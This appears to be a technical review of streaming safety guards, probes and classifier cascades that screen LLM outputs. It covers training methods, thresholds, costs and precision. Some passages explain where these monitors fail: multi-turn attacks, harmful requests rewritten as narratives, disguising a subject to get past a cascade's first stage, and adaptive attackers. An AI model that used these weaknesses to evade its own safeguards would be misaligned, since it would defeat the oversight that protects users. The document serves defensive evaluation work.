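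The guard reads the prompt as context but doesn't score it. Many guard models write their verdict as text, which would be slow to repeat after every token. HaloGuard 2.0 instead has a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at each token directly into a probability. On one H100 graphics processor, this takes about 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when the guard scans 64 answers at once.

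Training such a guard requires a label for every token, but most safety datasets have only one label per response. Lenin and colleagues derive token labels from response labels by finding the onset, the point in a response where harmful content begins. In an unsafe response, tokens before the onset are labeled 0 (safe) and those from the onset onward are labeled 1 (unsafe). In a safe response, every token is labeled 0. If an answer refuses and then complies, the onset is where the compliance begins. Responses on which two judges disagreed don't count in training.

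The training procedure then adjusts the guard to reduce this loss:

loss = sum of w(t) × CE(t) ÷ sum of w(t)

CE(t) is the cross-entropy at token t, a penalty that grows as the guard's probability moves away from the correct label. The weight w(t) is 5 for tokens within 16 tokens of the onset (3 in the second round of training) and 1 for all others. In a 200-token answer with its onset at token 101, the 33 tokens around the onset would carry about half the total weight at the first-round setting. This focuses training on the stretch of text where the guard's score should rise. If an answer is harmful from the first token, there is no such stretch, and every token has a weight of 1.

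### The stopping rule

A list of probabilities isn't yet a decision. If the scanner fired whenever one score passed a moderate threshold, a single odd token could end a harmless answer. If it waited for a long run of high scores, it could never catch a harmful answer of two or three words. HaloGuard 2.0 fires when either of these conditions is true:

- the current score is at least 0.975
- the current score and the one before it are both at least 0.70

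The first condition catches short, blatant answers, and the second catches answers that drift into harm. Suppose the first five scores are 0.40, 0.72, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.74. None reaches 0.975. The second and fourth scores are above 0.70, but each follows a score below 0.70, so the scanner lets the answer continue. It stops the answer at the fifth token because the fourth and fifth scores are both above 0.70. A simple threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at the second token.

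Later low scores can't reverse the decision. This makes sense for live text, since a service can't easily restart an answer it has cut off, but it gives the scanner many chances to wrongly flag a long harmless answer.

### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A guard can do well on ordinary benchmarks while making little use of the answer. In the data for HaloGuard 2.0's first round of training, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses (97.8%) were harmful from the first token, because models that comply with harmful requests usually start answering at once. Such data contains few answers that turn from safe to unsafe, so a guard can keep its training loss low by classifying the prompt and giving every token of the answer about the same score.

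Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other never does. The guard gets a pair right if it flags only the harmful answer.

| First version of HaloGuard 2.0 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Fired only on the harmful answer | 13.9% |
| Fired on both answers | 45.8% |
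| Fired on neither answer | 40.4% |
| Fired only on the harmless answer | 0% |

The guard classified both answers the same way about six times out of seven. It first flagged the harmful answers a median of 40 tokens before any harmful content appeared.

Lenin and colleagues also treat the zero in the last row as a sign that the guard ignored the answers, arguing that a guard that read them would sometimes get a pair backwards. This seems wrong, since a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either. The guard got about 46 pairs right and none backwards, which suggests that it took some account of the answer. The identical verdicts and the early flags are much better evidence that it relied mainly on the prompt. A later, intermediate version also raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the answer, which is similarly better evidence.

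The shortcut of judging an answer by its prompt matters because most answers to harmful prompts are safe. When Mishra and colleagues gave their classifiers only the prompts, more than half of the exchanges the classifiers would have blocked were safe. Ordinary test sets can hide this problem. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) reports that predictions from the prompt alone can be strong on a full dataset of responses but fall almost to chance when the safe and unsafe responses have matching prompts.

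*SafeRI* (2026) presents a scanner for models that handle images and text, and tests it on pairs of opening passages for the same XSTest prompts. The scanner had a recall of 92.0% and a precision of 88.5%, far better than the results of HaloGuard 2.0's first version on its own pairs. But the SafeRI test is probably easier. In each of its pairs, the safe passage refuses or redirects and the unsafe one shows willingness to comply, so a scanner could separate many of them by recognising a refusal. In the HaloGuard pairs, the harmless answer may discuss the same subject as the harmful one in similar words, without giving practical help.

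### Training on paired answers

Lenin and colleagues wrote a second training set to correct the first version's mistakes. It contains 106,043 responses. About half are unsafe, and a little over half of those begin with harmless text such as a caveat or an overview. A model generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact point where the harmful text began was known. An independent judge checked both labels in each pair.

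Two failed experiments showed why the pairs had to match closely. In the first, the researchers relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe answers to match them. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard learned to treat whole subjects as safe. In the second, the two answers in each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers think the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart. A high score on matched pairs can therefore be misleading too. In the final set, both answers in each pair come from the same model.

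Training a copy of the first version on the new set created another problem. The copy read the answers more closely, but its scores for safe and unsafe text were closer together, so no single threshold separated them as well as before. In an early round, it reached an average F1 score of 69.1% on the benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for the original. Retraining from scratch on both datasets reached 70.7%. The solution was to average the two models, parameter by parameter:

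released model = ½ × first version + ½ × corrected version

This can work because the corrected version started as a copy of the first, so their parameters still correspond. If one parameter were 0.2 in the first version and 0.4 in the corrected one, it would be 0.3 in the released model.

The averaging also brings back some of the old fault. In one comparison, the averaged model caught 47.6% of the harmful passages that began partway through an answer, while the corrected version alone caught 72.6%. The averaged model had the higher average F1 score, at 81.0% compared with 76.3%. Lenin and colleagues don't report a matched-pair score for their released model. If it resembles the averaged model in that comparison, it misses about half of the answers that turn harmful midway, the kind a streaming scanner most needs to catch. They suggest that a deployer who cares more about catching harm early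 might prefer a mixture weighted towards the corrected version.

### Benchmark results

Lenin and colleagues report that the released model's average F1 score on six English benchmarks was 83.6%, up from 72.8% for the first version. False alarms fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The changes varied widely across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | False positive rate, first version | False positive rate, released | Harmful responses missed, first version | Harmful responses missed, released |
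|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
| XSTest responses | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

The guard's weakest result is on WildGuardTest. Its F1 score there rose by 13 points, from 58.9% to 71.9%, but only because it raised far fewer false alarms. The released model missed about 85 of the 282 harmful responses, slightly more than the first version did.

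HaloGuard 2.0's average is almost identical to the 83.57% scored by the two larger versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which read the complete response and have at least five times as many parameters. It is 2.6 points above the best streaming guard in the comparison. But much of this result comes from HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard 2.0 came first. On each of the other four benchmarks, the best competing model scored 3.6 to 9.3 points higher.

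Results on other data will probably also be somewhat worse. The researchers chose the thresholds of 0.975 and 0.70 by trying many combinations on these six benchmarks. When they instead chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and scored the other half, the average fell only slightly, to 83.3%. But they also used the guard's errors on these benchmarks to guide the corrective training data, leaving out errors they attributed to the benchmarks' labels. Although they kept the test examples out of training, the guard was still trained on the kinds of case that appear in the test, and splitting the benchmarks in half doesn't correct for that.

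A second version covers 17 languages and has an average F1 score of 83.1% on a multilingual test. Its training data marks where the harmful content begins only in English responses. In other languages, every token of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, including any harmless opening. It missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. It also flags a response only after three high scores in a row, so it can't catch a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

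### Estimating the first unsafe token

Lenin and colleagues knew the exact onsets in their corrective data because they had a model write the two parts of each answer separately. Developers who start from existing responses have to find the onset afterwards. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method for this, which the team used to train a streaming guard called Qwen3Guard-Stream:

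1. Cut the response off after a given token and have several language models continue it.
2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judges complete responses, label each result. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.
3. Ask a large language model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. Take the first token that passes both checks as the onset, and give it and all later tokens the response's original label.

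The third step is needed because a harmless opening may lead almost inevitably to a harmful ending. In the tutoring example, nearly every continuation of "The capital of Australia is" would name Canberra, so the second step would probably mark "is" as a candidate. The judge in the third step should reject it, because the text up to that point doesn't contain the answer.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after two suspicious tokens in a row, whereas HaloGuard 2.0 can flag one on a single very high score. The Qwen Team reports that working with unfinished text lowers F1 by about two points compared with the version that reads complete responses. To test the timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In almost 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. Timing was harder to measure on another 569 examples that included a model's written reasoning,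 which tends to be long and disorganised. The guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of these examples.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the exact unsafe tokens in 300 responses, then compared the first of these with a guard's first flag. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM, another guard trained on token labels, both tended to flag too early, probably because they reacted to individual words. This finding and the previous one can both be true, since a flag may fall in the right sentence but before the word that makes it harmful. However, Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and they chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate.

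Reacting to alarming words also causes false alarms. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that might stop an answer about preventing an overdose as soon as the word "overdose" appears. They tested streaming guards on GPT-4o's answers to four sets of harmless but sensitive questions. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly stopped or blocked 28.4% of these answers on average, and the largest 11.4%.

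Their remedy is to add a second check whenever the small guard fires. The check predicts roughly how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe. The average rate of wrongful blocking was 7.2% with the second check and 28.7% without it. The average success rate of four jailbreak methods rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the model keeps writing while the second check runs, so when the first flag was right, the stop comes later. The Qwen Team, by contrast, told its judge not to predict the continuation. Both choices seem reasonable, because the label should describe the text so far, whereas a decision to interrupt an answer can take account of where it is probably going.

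### Learning from whole exchanges

Anthropic trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations while the model writes. The training data labels each exchange as a whole, without marking where any harm begins.

The obvious method, training the probe to predict the exchange's label at every token, can make it score harmless text too high. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two exchanges that share the same harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. The opening is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it about a 50% probability of being harmful.

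Training Anthropic's earlier output classifier raised a similar problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. Comparing every token's score with the label for the complete text made training stable. Using only the highest score so far was closer to how a streaming scanner works, because one high score is enough to stop an answer. But then only the highest-scoring token affected training at any point, and training could become unstable. The researchers combined the two methods, shifting gradually from one to the other during training.

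The probe has a smoother solution with two parts. It first calculates a logit for each token, which is a score that can be any number. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a positive one to a higher probability of harm, and a negative one to a lower probability. In training, the probe averages the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

smoothed logit at token t = (logit at t + the 15 logits before it) ÷ 16

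With a window of the last 16 scores, a single odd token has little effect. In use, the probe replaces this window with a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens. This uses slightly less memory, since the system stores only one number between tokens instead of 16.

The second part is a loss in which the tokens with the highest smoothed logits count most:

loss = sum of w(t) × CE(t)

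w(t) = exp(z(t) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(z ÷ τ) over all scored tokens

Here z(t) is the smoothed logit at token t, and CE(t) is the cross-entropy between the probe's probability at that token and the label for the whole exchange. The temperature τ controls how much more weight the loss gives to high-scoring tokens. A value near 0 would make the loss depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring token, and a very large value would weight all tokens equally. Anthropic uses τ = 1.

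Suppose an exchange has three scored tokens, with smoothed logits of -2, 0 and 3. The exponentials are about 0.135, 1 and 20.086, which add up to 21.221. Dividing each by the total gives the weights.

| Smoothed logit | Probability of harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 12% | 0.006 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.047 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.946 |

If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.09, compared with 0.96 if all three tokens had equal weight. The low score on the first token adds almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 2.92, compared with 1.29 under equal weights. One confident mistake in a harmless exchange therefore raises the training loss sharply, which matches its effect in use, where it would stop the answer.

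Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to obtain information related to weapons of mass destruction, collected from people whose earlier work hadn't been used to train it. They set the probe to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4% when the probe read every layer of the model. This was nearly as low as the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which helps explain why Anthropic uses a probe as the first stage of its production cascade.

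The test shows that the probe catches attacks but gives little evidence of how early it catches them. The researchers judged the complete response and counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even if most of the harmful content had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may make the probe look better than it is.

The loss also doesn't guarantee that the probe avoids the shortcut that HaloGuard 2.0's first version used. In a harmful exchange, the loss doesn't penalise a high score before the onset. Only harmless exchanges with similar openings discourage early high scores, so the training data still has to include enough safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts. Running the matched-pair test on the probe would be useful.

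### Other uses of internal activations

Fang and colleagues' NExT-Guard also reads internal activations, but it needs no labels for individual tokens and no further training of the guard model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of simpler features. The method selects the features, typically 32, that best distinguish safe exchanges from unsafe ones. At each token, the scanner adds up the values of these features, giving more weight to the most informative ones, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

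In tests by Fang and colleagues, NExT-Guard reached an average F1 score of 84.3% on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0% for the next-best streaming method. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, reports an average of only 63.4% for NExT-Guard on eight sets. On the three sets that both teams used, the Alibaba team's scores were about 5 to 9 points lower. Most of the difference in the averages came from the additional sets, especially XSTest, where NExT-Guard wrongly flagged 58.4% of safe responses. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Alibaba team ran the method on a general-purpose model instead of a guard model and had to choose the settings themselves. But it suggests that the features respond to sensitive subjects as well as to harm.

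To avoid labeling every token, PGuard's developers divide each training example into segments and label each segment. They then train the scanner only on tokens near the end of a segment, where there is enough context to classify the text. Some versions also keep a running memory of earlier tokens, which raised the average F1 score on text responses from 79.5% to as much as 86.0% with one of the models tested. Memory also made the scores steadier. When a version with one kind of memory flagged a response, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row about 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for versions without memory.

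The Alibaba team also found that PGuard raised its first flag within the first tenth of the text for 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected. But an early flag is easy to achieve if most unsafe responses in the test sets are harmful from the beginning, as they were in HaloGuard 2.0's first training set. A scanner that judged only the prompt would also flag early. Timing therefore has to be measured from the point where the harmful content begins, not from the start of the answer.

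### Waiting for the end of the sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens contain too little meaning to judge reliably. Its guard waits for the end of each sentence, then checks the prompt and everything written so far while the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has approved it, so the display runs about one sentence behind the model. Apart from a short wait at the start, this should cause little delay as long as the guard keeps up.

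They measured how many harmful responses each guard flagged within a given number of sentences, and how many safe responses it flagged at any point. These are some of the results on WildGuardTest:

| Guard | Flagged within one sentence | Within two | Within six | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
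| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

SentGuard did much better than the others here, but this measure also starts at the beginning of the answer and counts a flag before the onset as a success. When SentGuard classified the complete responses from the same benchmark, its F1 score was 80.0%. Given its low rate of false alarms, it can have caught only about four-fifths of the harmful responses. Unless the two tests treated its "uncertain" label differently, it must have flagged some harmful responses early but classified them as safe when given the whole text. The prompt may have triggered some of the early flags.

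A buffer, which holds back a short stretch of text before the user sees it, is useful with any guard. Without one, the user sees the harmful text written before the guard stops the answer, even when the flag is correct. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most dangerous subjects. But a buffer only helps if the guard flags the answer before the held text is released, and a one-sentence delay would be too short for many of the harmful answers that Qwen3Guard-Stream took several sentences to flag.

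## Screening all traffic: cascades, thresholds and false alarms

A provider can't know in advance which exchanges need scanning, so it has to scan all of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), warns that this could double the cost of a service if the scanner is a language model as capable as the one it protects. A cascade costs less because a cheap scanner checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive scanner. Anthropic and OpenAI use cascades, and Google DeepMind has tested one.

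### What a cascade costs

The average cost of scanning one exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

The formula can be checked against Anthropic's two-stage system, which the company built to reduce the compute its exchange classifier needed. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 units, or 77% of the total, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

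By this calculation, the cascade used less than half the compute of running the second stage on everything. But most of Anthropic's saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which would have used a third of the original exchange classifier's compute even without a cascade. The new system as a whole used 5.4 times less compute than the original, so the cascade accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures imply.

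Even with no escalation, compute would have fallen only from 0.43 to 0.33 units. To save more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, so it replaced that stage with the probe described in the last section, which reuses activations the protected model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero and the total compute is little more than e × c₂.

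### What the first stage misses

A cascade saves money by never showing most exchanges to its better scanner. If the first stage overlooks an attack, the second has no chance to catch it:

recall of the cascade = recall of the first stage × share of escalated attacks that the second stage flags

If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise it only to 95%.

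The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, even though this means escalating many harmless exchanges. Escalating one by mistake uses some extra computation but, unlike a mistaken refusal, doesn't itself deny the user an answer. Anthropic set the first threshold of its two-stage system so that the first stage caught the vast majority of attacks from the company's earlier red-teaming. This should work well against similar attacks, but it doesn't guarantee high recall on new kinds.

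The last threshold in the chain determines how many people get refused. Anthropic set it at a score exceeded by only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The exchange classifier, tuned to the same rate, refused less than 0.05% of production traffic. This difference favoured users, but it shows that a threshold tuned on one collection of conversations may behave quite differently on another.

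### The system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Anthropic's production system, the probe monitors every exchange while Claude is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then combines their logits, the unbounded scores explained in the last section:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

A probe logit of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier gives −3 (5%), the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%. If the classifier gives −1 (27%), the final score is 0.65, or 66%. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its own logit is far enough from zero.

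The probe's score is worth combining with the second-stage classifier's because the two make different mistakes. On red-teaming attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the scores can therefore catch attacks that the second-stage classifier would miss by itself, though not attacks that the probe never escalated. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to check its flags with a second classifier before refusing.

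Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which means that the scanner records verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. They compare the system with its three predecessors:

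| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost of the safeguards | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 red-teaming queries | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The reported amount of computation roughly fits the formula. Running the updated second stage on all traffic would take about 50% on this scale, a third of the exchange classifier's 150%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic to it would then take about 2.8%, compared with the reported 3.5%. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for its first published classifiers.

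The evidence that the production system is more robust than the two-stage cascade is much weaker. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the bounty results may understate what a determined expert could do.

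The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% for its first published system to 0.05%. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the reduction is about a third, and the production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those may have been real misuse.

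### OpenAI's search for dangerous subjects

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade in which fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, first check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier fires, the system escalates the content to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which threat category, if any, a response belongs to. The system blocks the response if the category is high-risk.

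A subject is probably easier to recognise than an attack, and allowing any one of several classifiers to escalate should raise the first stage's recall. However, a good subject classifier also escalates every harmless conversation about its subject. In a coding product, much ordinary work involves security, so the safety reasoner would have to review many harmless conversations. A disguise that hides the subject could also get past this design, since the safety reasoner receives only what the first stage escalates.

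For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has another set of activation classifiers that can pause an answer when the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then examines the text, and the answer either resumes or ends. If the classifiers raise a false alarm and the second check correctly identifies it, the user still gets the whole answer after a delay. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

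The delays and mistakes still affect legitimate users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the model's release, warns that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

OpenAI tests the cascade on deliberately difficult material, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and synthetic examples. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can't measure what share of flags would be correct in ordinary traffic.

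### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied only prompts and left outputs for future work, but a scanner for responses faces the same choice of thresholds. Their cascade uses two:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
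- If the score falls between them, a language model decides.

The probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, which Anthropic's probe can't do. The language model then handles only the uncertain cases. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

"Error" here is a weighted average. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are so rare, and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a benign question about security. The weights express a judgement about which mistakes matter most, so a provider with different priorities might choose another scanner. The individual error rates are more informative:

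| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

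The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so its signal is diluted in long text, as it is in many guard models. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed only 3% of attacks in very long prompts, despite being trained on short examples. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

The last two rows are more worrying for a cascade because, at this threshold, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and more than two-fifths of those that a language model had rewritten as narratives. A lower threshold would send more of these attacks to the second stage, but also more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless used the findings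 to deploy probes in Gemini against cyber misuse.

### How many flags are right

A false positive rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts. As with the earlier refusal counts, precision also depends on how common real misuse is (the base rate). The base rates in this example are assumptions.

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is real misuse, so a million exchanges contain 100 real cases. A system with 90% recall would catch 90 of them. If it raised 500 flags in total, the same rate as Anthropic's production system, 90 would be right and 410 wrong, a precision of 18%. Without further evidence, a reviewer should conclude that a flagged exchange was probably harmless.

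This happens even though the system makes very few mistakes on harmless exchanges. Its false positive rate is 410 ÷ 999,900, or about 0.041%. In general,

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. Keeping r at 90% and f at 0.041% gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Assumed real cases per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
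|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 410 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 410 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 406 | 96% |

A provider can rule out some of these base rates by counting its flags. If it sees 500 flags per million and its recall is 90%, there can't be more than about 556 real cases per million, because catching 90% of a larger number would produce more than 500 flags even without any false alarms. But if its recall is lower than it thinks, there could be many more real cases.

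The first stage of a cascade shouldn't refuse anything. If one exchange in 10,000 is real misuse, a first stage that escalates 5.5% of traffic would pass on 55,000 exchanges in a million, of which at most 100 would be real misuse. Refusing them all would turn away at least 54,900 harmless exchanges. Escalating them makes the second stage's job much easier, because real misuse could be as common as one in 550 among the exchanges it receives.

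Benchmarks don't show this problem because they contain far more misuse than real traffic. In the six used to test HaloGuard 2.0, between 16.7% and 57.4% of the responses are unsafe. Across all 12,347 responses, Lenin and colleagues report a precision of 84.1%, a recall of 80.5% and a false positive rate of 14.3%. If only one exchange in 10,000 were misuse, a guard with the same recall and false positive rate would raise about 143,000 false alarms per million exchanges, and its precision would be below 0.1%.

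Real traffic would probably be easier to screen, because harmless answers about sensitive subjects are less common in it than in benchmarks. The false positive rate would then be lower than 14.3%, but a deployer would have to measure it on its own traffic to find out by how much.

### Familiar and new prompts

Recall on a benchmark may not carry over to new prompts either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

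Young concludes that all the guards did substantially worse on new prompts than on public ones, but their accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it would miss every attack in both.

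Young's totals are enough to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. The estimates below are ranges because the guards' results on the 10 harmless new prompts are unknown.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
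| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new attacks. But Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so their accuracy seems to have fallen almost entirely because the sets contain different mixtures of prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught few harmful prompts in either set.

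Young suggests that the two guards whose performance dropped most may have seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young designed them to test ways of disguising a request. Some of their labels seem debatable too. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which any office worker might reasonably ask, so allowing it is arguably correct.

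The test gave the guards only prompts, so the result may not apply to exchange classifiers. It is still a good reason to distrust a guard's high score on a public benchmark until the guard has also done well on examples its developers couldn't have seen.

### Wrong labels and different policies

Debatable labels are also common in public benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0. They attributed 66.6% to mistakes by the guard, 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmark and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

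By its developers' standards, about a third of the guard's apparent errors were therefore not errors. If all 3,107 came from the six benchmarks, the intermediate version's error rate was about 25% by the original labels and 17% after the review. That difference is larger than many gaps between competing guards.

But the review could only improve the guard's results, because the researchers examined only the cases where the guard disagreed with the benchmark. They would have missed any cases where both were wrong. They also judged the disagreements against their own policy, which they had used to build the guard. Independent reviewers checking a random sample of all the verdicts would give a fairer estimate.

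Correcting the labels wouldn't settle the disagreements about policy, since there may be no single right answer. For example, HaloGuard 2.0's policy treats a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, but a company running a children's service might well want to flag such a response.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied this kind of mismatch with three guard models. Under their policy, a model breaks the rules if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if nothing harmful follows. WildGuard, whose training covers this case, caught 91% of such violations on one dataset. The other two guards were trained to detect harmful content, and on the same dataset they caught this violation about 12 percentage points less often than the kinds they were trained on.

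Sandoval and Topcu adapted guards without retraining them by adding small classifiers that read a guard's internal activations and estimate whether each verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy. The system reverses any verdict judged more likely wrong than right. This caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the guards had missed, depending on the guard and dataset. The change in the share of harmless exchanges blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0. On ordinary traffic, a 7-point rise would mean about 70,000 more false alarms per million exchanges, so a deployer would need to check for such a rise before using the method for screening.

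The same classifiers can also help a deployer detect changes in its traffic. In a simulation, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added ten kinds of harmful material that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. The monitor detected all ten, but typically only once the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic. That is more than a thousand times the base rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, so a small campaign by a few users would probably go unnoticed.

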